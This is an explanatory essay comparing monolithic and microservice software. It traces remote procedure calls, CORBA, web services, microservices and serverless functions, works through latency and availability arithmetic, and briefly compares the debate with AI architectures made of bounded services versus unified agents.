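# Swings between monolithic and microservice software, and what they suggest about AI systems

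## What it means to split a program into services

A monolith is a program that a team builds, deploys and runs as one unit. A microservice is a small program that a team deploys separately and that other programs reach over a network. An online shop or a video site can take either form, and its customers usually cannot tell which. During the 2010s many companies broke their monoliths into microservices, and some have since merged the pieces again. Lewis and Fowler (2014) reported in *Microservices*, an essay that helped establish the term, that the style was becoming many of their colleagues' default way to build business software. Nuthalapati (2026), in *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures*, described a pendulum swinging between the two styles. The software company Atlassian had gone from about 15 microservices in January 2016 to more than 1,300, while other organisations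 were merging theirs to cut costs and operating work.

### One order, one program

Suppose a shop sells books online and runs as a monolith. When a customer clicks "buy", the browser sends a request to the shop's server, where a single process handles it from start to finish. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system protects from other programs. The code that takes orders calls a function in the catalogue code, which returns the price and reserves a copy. It then calls the payment code, which charges the card, and the shipping code, which writes a delivery instruction. Each call jumps to another piece of code in the same memory, without crossing a network. The shipping code cannot be down while the ordering code runs, because they are part of the same program.

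All these parts keep their records in one database, so the ordering code can group its changes into a transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all. If the bank declines the card, the program abandons the transaction and the database discards the stock reservation, so programmers don't have to write code to undo it.

Deploying a program means putting a version of it into operation. When a developer changes a postage rule, the team rebuilds and deploys the whole shop, including the unchanged catalogue and payment code. When traffic grows, the team runs more copies of the whole shop and spreads requests among them.

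Even this shop depends partly on networks. Newman, in the O'Reilly book chapter *Just Enough Microservices* (2019), counts at least three computers in a typical monolithic system: the customer's, the server and the one that holds the database. Splitting the program adds many more network connections between parts that used to share memory.

### The same order through separate services

Now the shop's engineers divide the program. A small order service receives the customer's request, and separate catalogue, payment and shipping services do the rest. Each runs in its own process, often on its own machine, so they must send each other network messages instead of making function calls.

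One long-established way to send such a message is the remote procedure call (RPC), a request to code in another process or machine, written to look like an ordinary function call. In *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, Birrell and Nelson (1984) described an early working system they had built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The programmer first writes an interface, which in their system was mainly a list of procedure names with their argument and result types. A tool uses the interface to generate two pieces of connecting code, called stubs. When the order service needs a price, it makes an ordinary local call to its own stub. The stub puts the procedure's name and the book's number into packets, and communications software sends them, resending any that go missing. The stub on the catalogue's machine unpacks them and makes a local call to the real function. The caller waits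 while the result returns by the same route.

Birrell and Nelson pointed out that the program would still work if someone removed the stubs and joined its two halves on one machine. But the split program behaves like the joined one only while nothing breaks. Programmers using their system didn't have to write the communication code, but they still faced what Birrell and Nelson called the fundamental difficulties: timing, the independent failure of components, and the coexistence of separate execution environments. In the shop, the payment service may be down while the order service is running. Or the payment may go through but the reply get lost, in which case the order service cannot immediately determine whether the order has been paid.

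Lewis and Fowler also warned that converting each function call into an RPC produces too many messages and performs badly, so designers use fewer, larger requests. Where the monolith made separate calls for price, stock and weight, the order service sends one request that returns all three. If the order service needs every answer immediately, every service it depends on has to be running at that moment, which Newman calls temporal coupling. A message queue, which holds a message until the recipient is ready for it, reduces this dependence but makes the answer slower.

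The shop's one database becomes several. Richardson's *Pattern: Database per service* gives the usual rule that each service keeps its data private and other services access it only through that service's interface. Newman's example shows why. If a recommendation service reads the order service's tables directly, a developer who renames one of their columns breaks the recommendations, even though the orders themselves haven't changed.

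Under this rule, the program can no longer use a single transaction, because stock, payments and deliveries sit in different databases. Richardson's *Pattern: Saga* describes replacing it with a chain of local transactions, with compensating steps that undo the earlier ones if a later one fails. The order service records the order as pending. The catalogue service reserves a copy and makes that change final in its own database. The payment service then tries to charge the card. If the bank declines, a further message has to release the copy, and the order service marks the order as rejected. A programmer must design and write each undoing step. Nothing hides the half-finished order from other requests, so another customer may briefly find the book sold out when it is not.

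Each service can also be released separately. When the postage rule changes, the shipping team deploys the shipping service and leaves the others running. This works as long as the interface stays the same. If the shipping service begins to require each parcel's dimensions, the order service has to change too, and the two teams must agree on which version to release first.

Running four services, each perhaps in several copies, takes more administrative work than running one program, and most teams use tools for part of it. A container is a package that holds a program with the files it needs and runs with its own file system and its own share of processor and memory. A virtual machine is similar but includes a complete operating system, whereas containers on one computer share an operating system and so need fewer resources. Most engineers use "orchestration" to mean the automatic management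 of containers across a pool of machines. Orchestration software starts containers, replaces those that fail, adds copies under load and introduces new versions at a controlled pace. Kubernetes, which Google released as open source in 2014, is the best-known orchestration system. Nuthalapati cites a 2024 survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that hosts Kubernetes, in which 80 per cent of respondents ran it in production.

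Kubernetes' *Overview* objects to the word "orchestration" because, strictly, it means executing a fixed workflow. Kubernetes instead keeps comparing the system's actual state with the state its operator has specified and corrects any difference. Richardson uses "orchestration" in the strict sense, for a saga in which one coordinator sends each service its next instruction.

### Three meanings of "monolith"

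People who argue about monoliths are often talking about different things. Annett (2014), in *What Is a Monolith (Monoliths vs. Microservices)?*, separated three senses. A system can be a monolith in its codebase, when all the code sits in one place and compiles together. It can be a monolith in its deployment, when the team ships every part at the same time and in the same version. And it can be a monolith at run time, when one process does all the work. (Several identical copies of that process do not change the verdict.) The bookshop could combine these properties in various ways:

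| How the team arranges the shop | One codebase | One deployed unit | One running process |
|---|---|---|---|
| It compiles all the code together and runs it as one program | yes | yes | yes |
| It keeps catalogue, payment and shipping in separate codebases, then links them into one program | no | yes | yes |
| It compiles one package and installs it everywhere at once, with a setting that makes each machine do only one part's work | yes | yes | no |
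| It does the same, but updates the shipping machines on Tuesday and the payment machines on Thursday | yes | no | no |
| It keeps separate codebases and processes, but can only release them all together | no | yes | no |
| It keeps separate codebases and processes, and releases each when it likes | no | no | no |

Annett advised against building a monolith and then spreading it over several machines that each expose a part of it. Newman calls separate services that have to be deployed together a distributed monolith, and in his experience it has the drawbacks of both forms without enough of the advantages of either. In practice, a system can be split in some ways and not in others. Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) describes how Segment, a company that forwards customer data to other firms' tools, split its forwarding program into a separate service for each tool but for a time kept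 all the code in one repository. After Segment's engineers merged the services, the single service ran as more than 3,000 processes.

Definitions of "monolith" still vary. Dev Leader's *What Is a Monolith?* (2026) requires one codebase, one deployment unit and one process, while Newman defines the term by deployment. Under either definition, the code may be tidy or messy, and the team may be able to release it often or only rarely. InfoQ's *Monoliths from a Microservices Perspective* (2014) mentions that the online marketplace Etsy claimed to deploy its monolith more than 50 times a day.

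### Boundaries in the code and boundaries at run time

A service boundary is both logical and physical. A logical boundary limits what one part of the code can access in another. In the monolithic bookshop, the payment code can offer a function that charges a card but keep the card records private, so the compiler rejects any shipping code that tries to read them. A physical boundary puts parts in separate processes or on separate machines, so they must exchange messages at run time.

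Logical and physical boundaries don't always coincide. A modular monolith is deployed as one program but has enforced logical boundaries inside it. A shipping service that runs on its own machine but reads the order service's tables has a physical boundary but a poor logical one. Databases can also be separated either way. Richardson notes that each service can have its own database server, or its own tables on a shared server, with login credentials that give it access only to those tables. He recommends some barrier of this kind because developers will otherwise be tempted to bypass the service's interface.

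Brown (2018) argued in *Modular Monoliths* that well-defined components inside one process can already hide their data, focus on one business task and be swapped for another implementation. Separate services add the ability to deploy, upgrade, replace and scale each part individually, and to build the parts with different technologies. Brown therefore told his audience not to adopt microservices merely because their monolith was a mess. Lewis and Fowler put more weight on using physical boundaries to keep the logical ones intact. In their experience, the divisions inside a monolith take a lot of discipline to maintain, and they reported a common belief that explicit service boundaries decay less because they are hard to patch around. They added that too few microservice systems were old enough to test this belief.

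### The benefits claimed for services

Newman ranks independent release above the other benefits. The shipping team can deploy a new postage rule without waiting for the payment team, and if something goes wrong, developers have less changed code to search. Large groups of developers benefit most, since people who work on one program get in each other's way. NIST, the US standards agency, attributed the spread of microservices partly to their smaller codebases, which make development, testing and deployment faster.

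Independent scaling means adding capacity only to the services that need it. Far more people browse the bookshop than buy from it, so the team can run twenty copies of the catalogue service and two of the payment service, while a monolith would need twenty copies of everything. Services also let each team choose its own language and database. Lewis and Fowler imagined a simple reports page in Node.js beside a C++ component that has to respond almost in real time. A monolith can also mix languages, but in their experience that is less common.

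Fault isolation is the hope that a failure in one service won't spread to others. If a bug in the shipping code exhausts the memory of its process, the operating system stops that process, and customers can keep browsing and paying while the order service holds their deliveries for later. According to Nuthalapati, the failure stays contained provided that fallbacks exist, so in this example someone must already have written the code that holds the deliveries.

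Security separation limits the spread of information in much the same way as fault isolation limits the spread of faults. Newman describes a warehouse service that receives the full record of every order, possibly including credit card details it doesn't need. He replaces the record with a "pick instruction" that lists what to pack and where to send it. With the same separation in the bookshop, an intruder who took over the shipping service would find addresses but no card numbers, and couldn't use that service's database credentials to read the payment service's records.

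### The parallel with AI

Some researchers expect advanced AI to consist of many bounded services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general intelligence could belong to a whole collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task on request and pursues no goals beyond it. Building a new service is itself such a task, so the collection could extend itself to whatever work people wanted done, as a summary on the forum LessWrong explains. Others expect unified agents, which are single AI systems that plan and act across many kinds of task in pursuit of goals. A critic quoted in Hanson's post *How Lumpy AI Services?* accepts that services would come first but expects a "monolithic AGI agent" (AGI being artificial general intelligence) to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one, because systems trained end to end have tended to beat systems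 assembled from designed parts. The word "monolithic" comes from software. Some writers take the software industry's move to microservices as a sign of where AI is heading, but later decisions to merge services back together seem to suggest the opposite. How much either change tells us about AI depends on why engineers split their programs and why some of them later reversed course.

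## From CORBA to serverless functions: the successive waves of distributed software

Companies ran programs that called one another across networks long before the word "microservice" became common. Since the early 1990s the software industry has promoted four broad ways of building such programs: distributed objects, web services, microservices and serverless functions. These waves overlapped, and complaints about each shaped the next.

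### Distributed objects

In the early 1990s, programmers who wanted programs on two different kinds of machine to work together often had to write all the communication code by hand. Henning remembered this as a nightmare in *The Rise and Fall of CORBA*. Tools for remote calls existed, but they worked only with the C language and the Unix operating system. A consortium called the Object Management Group wrote the Common Object Request Broker Architecture (CORBA), a standard meant to connect programs regardless of language or hardware. Chappell (1998) complained in *The Trouble With CORBA* that the first version, completed in 1991, did not specify how different suppliers' products should exchange messages. According to Henning, version 2.0 filled that gap in 1997.

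CORBA extended the remote procedure call to objects. An object is data combined with the functions that work on it, such as a shopping basket with functions for adding a book and computing the total. The programmer described those functions in an interface definition language, and a tool generated stubs from the description, much as in Birrell and Nelson's system. The ordering program obtained a reference to a basket and called its "total" function. If the basket was on another machine, software called an object request broker found it, sent the request and brought back the answer. The programmer wrote the same line of code wherever the basket was, so in principle the team could decide later which objects to put on which machine.

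Microsoft promoted DCOM (the Distributed Component Object Model) as its alternative to CORBA, but it worked only on Windows. Enterprise JavaBeans was simpler to program but worked only in Java. Neither could connect everything in a large company with a mixture of systems.

CORBA was hard to use. Henning describes a component whose interface took more than 200 lines to define when about 30 would have been enough. CORBA traffic was unencrypted, and each service needed its own opening in the company's firewall, which security departments were unwilling to allow. CORBA also lacked an adequate way to upgrade a system gradually, so changing an interface generally forced the team to replace every part of the application at once. Such a system had the overhead of network calls but lacked the benefit that Newman ranks first, the ability to release each part independently.

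Henning mostly blamed the consortium, whose members approved specifications that nobody had implemented and tended to merge competing proposals instead of choosing one. He knew the process from working on CORBA from 1995 to 2002, but by the time he wrote, in 2006, he was chief scientist of a firm with a rival product. Interest in CORBA had peaked in about 1999, according to the University of Colorado's *Lecture 04*.

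### Why remote objects are different

While CORBA was still on the rise, four engineers at Sun Microsystems raised an objection that better committee work would not have answered. In *A Note on Distributed Computing*, Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) argued against the idea that a program can treat remote objects like local ones. Supporters of that idea expected developers to write an application without considering where its objects would run, then move objects between machines to make it faster, and deal with crashes and broken connections last. Waldo and colleagues identified four differences between local and remote objects as obstacles to this approach.

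The most obvious of the four differences is latency, the delay between a request and its answer. At the time, a remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one. Supporters replied that hardware would get faster, and that tools would show which objects exchanged the most messages so engineers could put them on the same machine. Waldo and colleagues accepted that this might work one day, and considered latency the least fundamental difference.

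Memory access is a deeper problem. Within one process, a function can pass another function a pointer, the memory address of some data. That address is meaningless on a different machine. A system could hide the difference by controlling every access to memory, but programmers would then have to give up pointers even in local code. Hiding it only partly is worse, because programmers who believe that remote calls are like local ones will pass pointers that don't work.

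Partial failure means that one component stops while the others carry on. When a program on a single machine crashes, all of it stops, or the operating system can identify which part has failed. On a network, the caller cannot distinguish a dead machine from a broken connection. Waldo and colleagues imagine a program that adds jobs to a remote queue. When it gets no reply, it tries again, and some jobs run two or three times because the first request had arrived. Improving the queue's implementation would not fix this, because two identical requests might both be genuine. The queue can recognise a duplicate only if every request carries an identification number, which means changing the interface. In the bookshop, the same mistake could charge a customer twice.

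The last difference is concurrency, which means that several callers may use an object at the same time. This can also happen within one process, where the programmer can control the order of the calls and a single operating system can coordinate them, but separate machines have no common coordinator.

Waldo and colleagues thought it was at least logically possible to hide the first two differences, but not partial failure or concurrency. Designers who treat every object as local get a system that breaks when the network fails. If they treat every object as remote instead, even the simplest local call has to allow for lost messages, which makes ordinary programming as hard as distributed programming.

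Their main evidence was Sun's own Network File System (NFS), which let programs open files on another machine with the same commands they used for a local disk. Those commands had no good way to report that the other machine had stopped responding. Administrators could have NFS return an error, but older programs were not written to handle one and could corrupt their files. Most instead made programs wait until the server came back, though one crash might then freeze many workstations. Waldo and colleagues still called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application anyone had produced, but they argued that reusing the local-disk interface confined it to fairly small groups of machines in one place under one administration. NFS is a single case, and their latency figures are long out of date, but their reasoning about partial failure does not depend on hardware speed.

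Engineers at Sun also compiled the "fallacies of distributed computing", a list usually credited to Peter Deutsch. It names eight false assumptions that programmers make about networks: the network is reliable, latency is zero, bandwidth is infinite, the network is secure, its layout never changes, it has one administrator, transport costs nothing, and the network is the same throughout.

Fowler reduced the warning to a "First Law of Distributed Object Design": don't distribute your objects. Fowler (2014) explained in *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects* that the law applied to objects meant to work equally well locally and remotely. He argued that the two cases need different interfaces, because remote calls have to be fewer and larger than local ones. He thought microservices did not break the law, because none of their advocates he had talked to claimed that remote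 calls could be treated like local ones. He still preferred a monolith by default, since small services can push complexity into the connections between them, where it is harder to see.

### Web services

Demand for connections between programs kept growing while CORBA declined. Companies that had built online businesses on web pages had to write programs that extracted data from HTML, the language of those pages, which made their systems brittle. In late 1999, Microsoft and the firm DevelopMentor published SOAP, which let programs instead exchange structured messages in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data.

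The owner of a SOAP service published a file in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL) that listed the available operations. A tool on the caller's side turned the file into a stub, which wrote each call as an XML message and sent it by HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The service replied in the same format. The call was still an RPC, but it could pass through the firewall opening that companies already kept for web traffic. Henning thought it naive to count this as an advantage, though he believed it had done much for SOAP's popularity.

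Service-oriented architecture (SOA) applied the same approach to a whole company. Each system offered its operations through a published interface, and other systems used that interface instead of reaching into its database. But people used the label for many incompatible designs, and InfoQ reports that Fowler called the term practically meaningless in a 2014 talk. In many companies the messages passed through an enterprise service bus (ESB), which the consultant Jim Webber said stood for "Erroneous Spaghetti Box". The bus was a central product that routed and translated messages and could apply business rules on the way.

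Committees added so many standards to SOAP, known together as WS-*, that experienced developers began to recognise the pattern from CORBA. *Corba and so on* (2006) recorded a joke that always got a laugh: "WS-* is becoming CORBA, only with angle brackets to make it slower". (XML puts its labels in angle brackets.) Henning expected web services to go the same way as CORBA. The elaborate standards lost ground, but developers kept sending structured messages over HTTP and hiding databases behind published interfaces.

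### Why Amazon and Netflix split anyway

Some of the most influential splits of software into services owed little to any standard. Amazon's engineers drew up a plan for services in 1998, which Werner Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, later published in All Things Distributed's *The Distributed Computing Manifesto* (2022). Amazon's programs read and wrote its databases directly, so changing how the data was arranged meant changing the programs too. The engineers wanted to handle ten times as many orders, and proposed that programs reach the data only through services.

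They also saw that Amazon would lose an advantage of its central database, where a customer's new credit card number took effect everywhere at once. If an order instead travelled from one service to the next as a message, a correction would have to reach whichever service had the order by then.

The case for change in the 1998 plan rests mostly on scale and the trouble with shared data. Looking back, Vogels gave more weight to the independence of teams. *From Monolithic to Distributed Architectures* (2019) quotes his recollection that in 1998 every development team worked on the same application and had to coordinate every release with all the others. In the mid-2000s he told Gray, in *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, that Obidos, the main website program, had kept growing until 2001, when it could no longer evolve. Parts that needed to grow separately had no clear owner and shared resources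 with code their developers didn't know.

Amazon then gave each service to one team, which designed, built and ran it. By the time of the interview, Amazon had hundreds of services, and its home page called more than 100 of them. Vogels said he had no simple answer for how to test such a system. Amazon's internal services used the WSDL standard to describe their interfaces but sent messages by the company's own, more efficient means.

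Large firms accept such difficulties mainly because teams can then release their work independently, which becomes more valuable as the number of teams grows. If fifty teams share one program, a faulty change by one can delay the other forty-nine, and somebody has to organise a common timetable. A company with a single team has no other teams to wait for. Lewis and Fowler connect this to the programmer Melvin Conway's 1968 remark that organisations produce designs which copy their own lines of communication.

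According to Netflix (2016), the company began its move to the cloud after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days in August 2008. Its engineers decided to replace single points of failure with systems spread over many machines, which they rented in Amazon's cloud. They thought that moving their existing programs unchanged would bring the old problems along, so over seven years they rebuilt almost everything, turning a monolith into hundreds of microservices. They shut down the last of the streaming service's own data centres in January 2016. Teams no longer had to go through a central release process or wait weeks for hardware. Netflix also reported that availability improved steadily, while the number of streaming members grew to eight times its 2008 level.

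These results don't show how much the services contributed. Netflix changed its hardware, databases, architecture and organisation together, and the account comes from Netflix itself. Fowler pointed to Etsy and Facebook, which had done well with much more monolithic systems, and noted that the proper comparison would be with the same company had it chosen differently. Amazon and Netflix show that services can support very large operations with many independent teams, but it is harder to establish whether they needed hundreds of services to do it.

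### Microservices

By 2014 enough companies were working this way for Lewis and Fowler to describe it as a style. In *Microservices* they defined it as building a single application from small services, each running in its own process and communicating by lightweight means, often HTTP. Each service handles a business task such as payment, whereas older designs often divided systems into technical layers such as the database and the user interface. Automated machinery deploys each service independently, and the services have very little central management.

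Lewis and Fowler listed these as common characteristics and did not claim that the style was new. A group of software architects had discussed the word "microservice" at a workshop near Venice in May 2011 and settled on it a year later. Netflix had called its version "fine-grained SOA". *10 years of 'microservices'* (2022) describes a talk in Kiev in April 2012 that recommended collections of independently deployable services without using the new name.

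Typically, the bookshop's order service sends an HTTP request for a book's record and the catalogue service returns a short document. Alternatively, the order service puts a message on a queue that only delivers it. Lewis and Fowler called this approach "smart endpoints and dumb pipes", meaning that business rules belong in the services and the connections between them should be as simple as possible. Microservices thus kept SOA's published interfaces but dropped the clever bus. Their advocates also gave up CORBA's attempt to make remote calls look local. Netflix used a set of tools called the Simian Army to make services, and even whole data centres, fail during the working day so that engineers could check whether the rest of the system kept working.

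According to Lewis and Fowler, cloud computing, and Amazon's in particular, had also made it simpler to build, deploy and operate many services. A team that wanted another service in 1998 might have had to buy another machine, but by 2014 it could rent one within minutes.

The disappointments came mainly from the number of services. Nuthalapati notes that each one needs a place to run, a release pipeline, monitoring, logs and security controls. Diagnosing a problem with one customer's request is also much harder when the request has passed through dozens of services. Lewis and Fowler had already warned that the right boundaries are difficult to find and that moving code between services takes far more work than moving it within a program. They also advised teams to merge two services that they repeatedly had to change together, so merging services later does not necessarily mean rejecting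 microservices.

### Serverless functions

A microservice normally runs all the time, even when nobody is using it, and someone has to look after the machines. With serverless functions, the cloud provider manages the machines, runs code on demand and bills for its use. AWSInsider's *AWS Lambda Usage Profile* (2020) reports that Amazon's version, AWS Lambda, first appeared in late 2014.

Suppose the bookshop needs an invoice for every order. A developer writes a function that produces the invoice, then configures the provider to run it whenever a message arrives in the order queue. The provider starts the function, gives it the message and lets it finish. If a message keeps failing, the queue can set it aside for someone to examine. A function can also answer a customer directly. Datadog's *State of Serverless 2022* (2022) describes how a gateway receives the request, triggers the function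 and returns the response.

The arrangement suits short, occasional jobs. A function cannot rely on data left in memory from its previous run, so it has to fetch what it needs from a database or file store. One that has not run for a while starts slowly, and providers stop functions that run for too long. These limits matter little for an invoice, but they matter more when a steady flow of work passes through many functions in turn, and the data transfers and the provider's charges add up, as a team at Amazon's Prime Video discovered. Many customers have since chosen serverless containers, where the provider still runs the machines but a team can package a whole program. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that 46 per cent of its customers with containers ran some of them this way in 2023, up from 31 per cent two years earlier (Datadog, 2023).

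Serverless use in 2025 and 2026 is hard to measure with one number because the surveys count different things. An early Datadog report, which ITOps Times summarised, found that half of the AWS users among Datadog's own customers had adopted Lambda, counting any that ran at least five functions in a month. A survey that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) published with the research firm SlashData found that 77 per cent of backend developers used at least one "cloud native" technology. CNCF's *State of Cloud Native Development Q1 2026* (2026) lists serverless computing as only one item in that category, alongside containers, Kubernetes and several others.

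CNCF (2026) reported that 82 per cent of container users ran Kubernetes in production. FAUN.dev's *The Cloud Native Tipping Point* gives the same percentage and lists a survey result that only 11 per cent of organisations use serverless frameworks. A company can run functions without such a framework, so this second-hand figure does not contradict Datadog's. Meanwhile, container users have gained some of the flexibility that made functions attractive. Datadog's *State of Containers and Serverless* reports that the share of Kubernetes organisations that automatically add and remove copies of a program as demand changes rose from about 55 per cent in early 2024 to over 64 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Companies now commonly use serverless functions alongside containers, and these figures give no sign that functions are replacing containers.

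### Swings and lasting tools

Nuthalapati's image of a pendulum suggests that the industry moves back and forth between the same two positions. One way to test this is to count the separately deployed units in a typical system of one kind, such as an online shop. A swing has happened if that number rises across many companies and later falls across many of them, or the reverse. Replacing one method of making remote calls with another is not a swing, and neither is a single company merging its services.

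By this definition, the four waves were not a swing, because each divided software in some way. Most customers who gave up on CORBA looked for another way to connect separate programs. Something closer to a retreat may have happened in the early 2000s. *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects* (Calcado, 2017) describes practitioners who were fed up with distributed objects, a mood Fowler's law expressed, and the return of small distributed parts about ten years later. This is one practitioner's account and includes no count of systems. However, Amazon was breaking up Obidos in those same years.

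Waldo and colleagues noticed a different cycle, in which designers tried about every ten years to make remote calls resemble whatever style of programming was popular: messages in the 1970s, procedure calls in the 1980s and objects in the 1990s. Each time, the share of applications that were distributed hardly grew. Advocates of microservices broke with this habit of hiding the network when they told programmers to expect slow and failed calls.

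The recent mergers of microservices fit the definition better, since they reduce the number of deployed units. They would count as a swing if enough companies had carried them out. Even then, the companies would not be back where they started, because much of what engineers built for separate services also works for a single program. CORBA and then web services adopted RPC's practice of describing interfaces in a form that a tool can turn into code. Netflix published its tools for coordinating services, finding them and coping with their failures, so other companies did not have to build their own. Automated deployment, which Lewis and Fowler considered essential for microservices, is just as useful for a monolith.

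If the bookshop's engineers merged their four services today, they would probably put the resulting program in a container, use Kubernetes to replace any copy that failed, and release new versions whenever they liked. Amazon's developers had no Kubernetes in 1998. These tools have made both monoliths and separate services easier to run, so a team choosing between them now has to weigh both improvements. However, tools can do little to reduce the time and work it takes to send a message from one process to another.

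## What it costs to cross a service boundary

When the bookshop's order service requests a price from the catalogue service, the catalogue code may find it in a few microseconds (millionths of a second). The request and reply usually take much longer to travel, and the processors at both ends do extra work. In a monolith, the same lookup is a function call and adds almost no time or processing. Whether the difference matters depends mostly on how much work each call does and how many calls one customer's click triggers.

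### One call, step by step

*A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls* (Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) divides each remote call at Google into nine stages, only one of which is the work the caller wants done. In the bookshop, the request first waits in a queue on the order service's machine until a processor and the network are free. The stub then packs it into a string of bytes, which the RPC software may also compress and encrypt. To send the bytes, the program makes a system call, a request to the operating system's core (the kernel), which controls the network hardware. The bytes cross the network and wait in a second queue on the catalogue's machine, where software decrypts and unpacks them. The catalogue code then looks up the price. The reply waits in a queue, is packed, crosses the network and waits in one last queue. The paper calls the eight stages other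 than the lookup the "RPC latency tax".

Most messages between services are small. For half of the procedures measured, the typical request was under 1,530 bytes and the typical reply under 315, so the fixed work of handling a message often matters more than its length.

A service also has to verify who is calling. In a monolith, the payment code can accept calls from the ordering code without checking their source because both belong to the same program, but a payment service will receive messages from anything that can reach it over the network. Nuthalapati notes that every call between services therefore needs authentication. The order service might attach a signed token to each request, or the two machines might check each other's digital certificates when they open a connection. If they keep the connection open, they can make many calls after a single certificate check.

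Sometimes no reply comes, so engineers have to choose how long the order service waits before it tries again. If a call normally takes half a millisecond and the service waits 50 milliseconds, one lost message makes that call about a hundred times slower. If it waits only 1 millisecond, it will often repeat requests that the catalogue was about to answer. At Google, 1.9 per cent of calls ended in an error, though this overstates how often something broke. Cancellations made up 45 per cent of the errors, and Seemakhupt and colleagues suspect that most were deliberate, because engineers sometimes send a request to two machines and cancel the slower one. Another 20 per cent were requests for something the service could not find.

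### Twenty calls in a row

On a current processor, a function call takes a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A message to another process on the same machine usually takes microseconds. Both figures are rules of thumb and vary with the hardware and operating system. Blinowski, Ojdowska and Przybyłek (2022), in *Monolithic vs. Microservice Architecture*, explain that messages between processes go through the kernel, which usually has to copy the data. Designers of microkernels have spent decades trying to make such messages faster.

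Within a data centre, the fastest calls that Seemakhupt and colleagues recorded took hundreds of microseconds, including the time to do the requested work. For half of the procedures, the typical call spent less than 0.4 ms on the network and in the RPC software, and a similar time in queues. A round trip between Google's most distant data centres takes about 200 ms. Most of that is signal travel time, which better software can't remove.

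Suppose the order service makes twenty calls and needs each answer before it can make the next. The delays add up, and with rounded figures for each kind of call the totals are:

| Kind of call | One call | Twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Function call in one process | 5 nanoseconds | 0.0001 ms |
| Message between processes on one machine | 5 microseconds | 0.1 ms |
| Call within a data centre | 0.5 ms | 10 ms |
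| Call between the most distant data centres | 200 ms | 4 seconds |

A customer won't notice 10 ms, since web pages that respond within about 100 ms feel quick. But if each of those twenty services makes twenty sequential calls of its own, each outer call takes 10.5 ms and the customer waits 210 ms, plus the time the services spend on the work itself.

Engineers can shorten the wait by making calls at the same time. The order service can ask for a book's price and weight together, but it should reserve the copy before charging the card. An article in ACM Queue about Google Search describes how engineers there trace the "critical path", the sequence of steps that determines how long a request takes. Speeding up a step outside that path doesn't shorten the customer's wait, because some other step is still running.

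### Waiting for the slowest reply

When a request calls services in parallel and needs all their answers, it has to wait for the slowest, so delays that are rare in each service become common for customers. Engineers use the term "tail latency" for the response time of the slowest few per cent of requests.

Suppose a request must wait for every service it calls, and each service answers quickly 99 times out of 100, independently of the others. If the request calls 100 services, the chance that they all answer quickly is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the request is slow 63 per cent of the time. With only four services, it would be slow about 4 per cent of the time. To get that figure down to 1 per cent with 100 services, each service could be slow only about once in 10,000 replies.

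Real delays are partly correlated. If one congested network slows many services at once, the slow replies fall on the same requests, so fewer customers notice. The effect is still large in practice. At one Google service that spread each request over a very large number of servers, a randomly chosen server finished within 10 ms in 99 per cent of cases. All of the servers finished within 140 ms in 99 per cent of cases, and waiting for the last 5 per cent of them accounted for half of those 140 ms.

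Slow replies have many causes, including other programs on the same machine, background maintenance, long queues and the sleep mode that saves power when a processor core is idle. A core in deep sleep takes longer to wake, as Kanev (2016) points out in *Efficiency in warehouse-scale computers*, and an incoming request may have to wait for it.

Engineers can't remove every cause of slow responses, so they also work around slow machines. If the first copy of a service hasn't replied after a short delay, the caller sends the same request to a second copy and uses whichever answer arrives first. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 values from a database on 100 servers, 99.9 per cent of reads finished within 1,800 ms. Sending a second request after 10 ms cut that to 74 ms and added only 2 per cent more requests. Repeating a request is safe for a price lookup but not for a payment, which might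 go through twice.

### Thirty services that all have to be up

The same multiplication applies to outages. Suppose an order needs thirty services that fail independently, and each is up 99.9 per cent of the time. All thirty are up at once about 97 per cent of the time (0.999^30). In a 30-day month, each service is down for about 43 minutes, but the shop can't take orders for about 21 hours.

This calculation sometimes overstates the downtime that a split causes. If the thirty parts ran in one process and a serious bug in any of them crashed it, their failures would combine in the same way. A split adds more machines, network connections and separate releases, each of which can fail even when the code is correct. It also gives the team ways to reduce the combined downtime. With a queue for deliveries, for example, an order no longer needs the shipping service to be running. The team can also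 run two copies of each service. If the copies fail independently and either can do the job, both are down only one millionth of the time, and all thirty services are available about 99.997 per cent of the time. The real gain is smaller because a faulty release can take down both copies together.

### How much time Google spends on calls

These calculations use assumed figures, but Seemakhupt and colleagues measured a real system. They analysed more than 700 billion calls made in a single day to over 10,000 procedures, along with 23 months of usage records. On average, the RPC tax took only 2.0 per cent of the time between sending a request and receiving the reply. The network accounted for a little over half of this tax, and queues and RPC software accounted for the rest.

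The average is so low largely because a few procedures run for a very long time. The slowest 1,000 procedures made up 1.1 per cent of calls but 89 per cent of the total time. For the median procedure, the tax was 8.6 per cent. In the tenth of procedures with the highest overheads, it took up 38 per cent of a typical call and 96 per cent of a call at the 90th percentile.

The 2 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what Google would save by merging its services, for two reasons. When one service calls another while handling a request, the measurement counts that whole call, including its time on the network, as the first service's own work. Google's internal services are also fairly large. Seemakhupt and colleagues describe them as service-oriented and say Google has not broken them into the smallest possible units. Smaller services would do less work per call, so the tax would probably take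 a larger share.

The main source of delay depends on the kind of work a service does. The RPC software was the largest part of the delay for a store that looks up small values in memory, while computation was the largest part for a service that runs machine-learning models. The researchers also estimated how many of the slowest 5 per cent of calls would no longer have been slow if one stage had taken its usual time. For the machine-learning service, the figure was 68 per cent for computation and no more than about 1 per cent for any other stage. For a cache that held data on solid-state disks, the highest figure was 34 per cent, for the queue on the receiving machine.

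A service boundary adds little to the running time when the work behind it takes much longer than the call. Adding 0.5 ms to a job that takes 50 ms makes it 1 per cent longer. But if the job is a lookup that takes 0.05 ms, the call takes ten times as long as the work, and a program that makes thousands of such calls will spend most of its time on messages.

### How much processor time goes on calls

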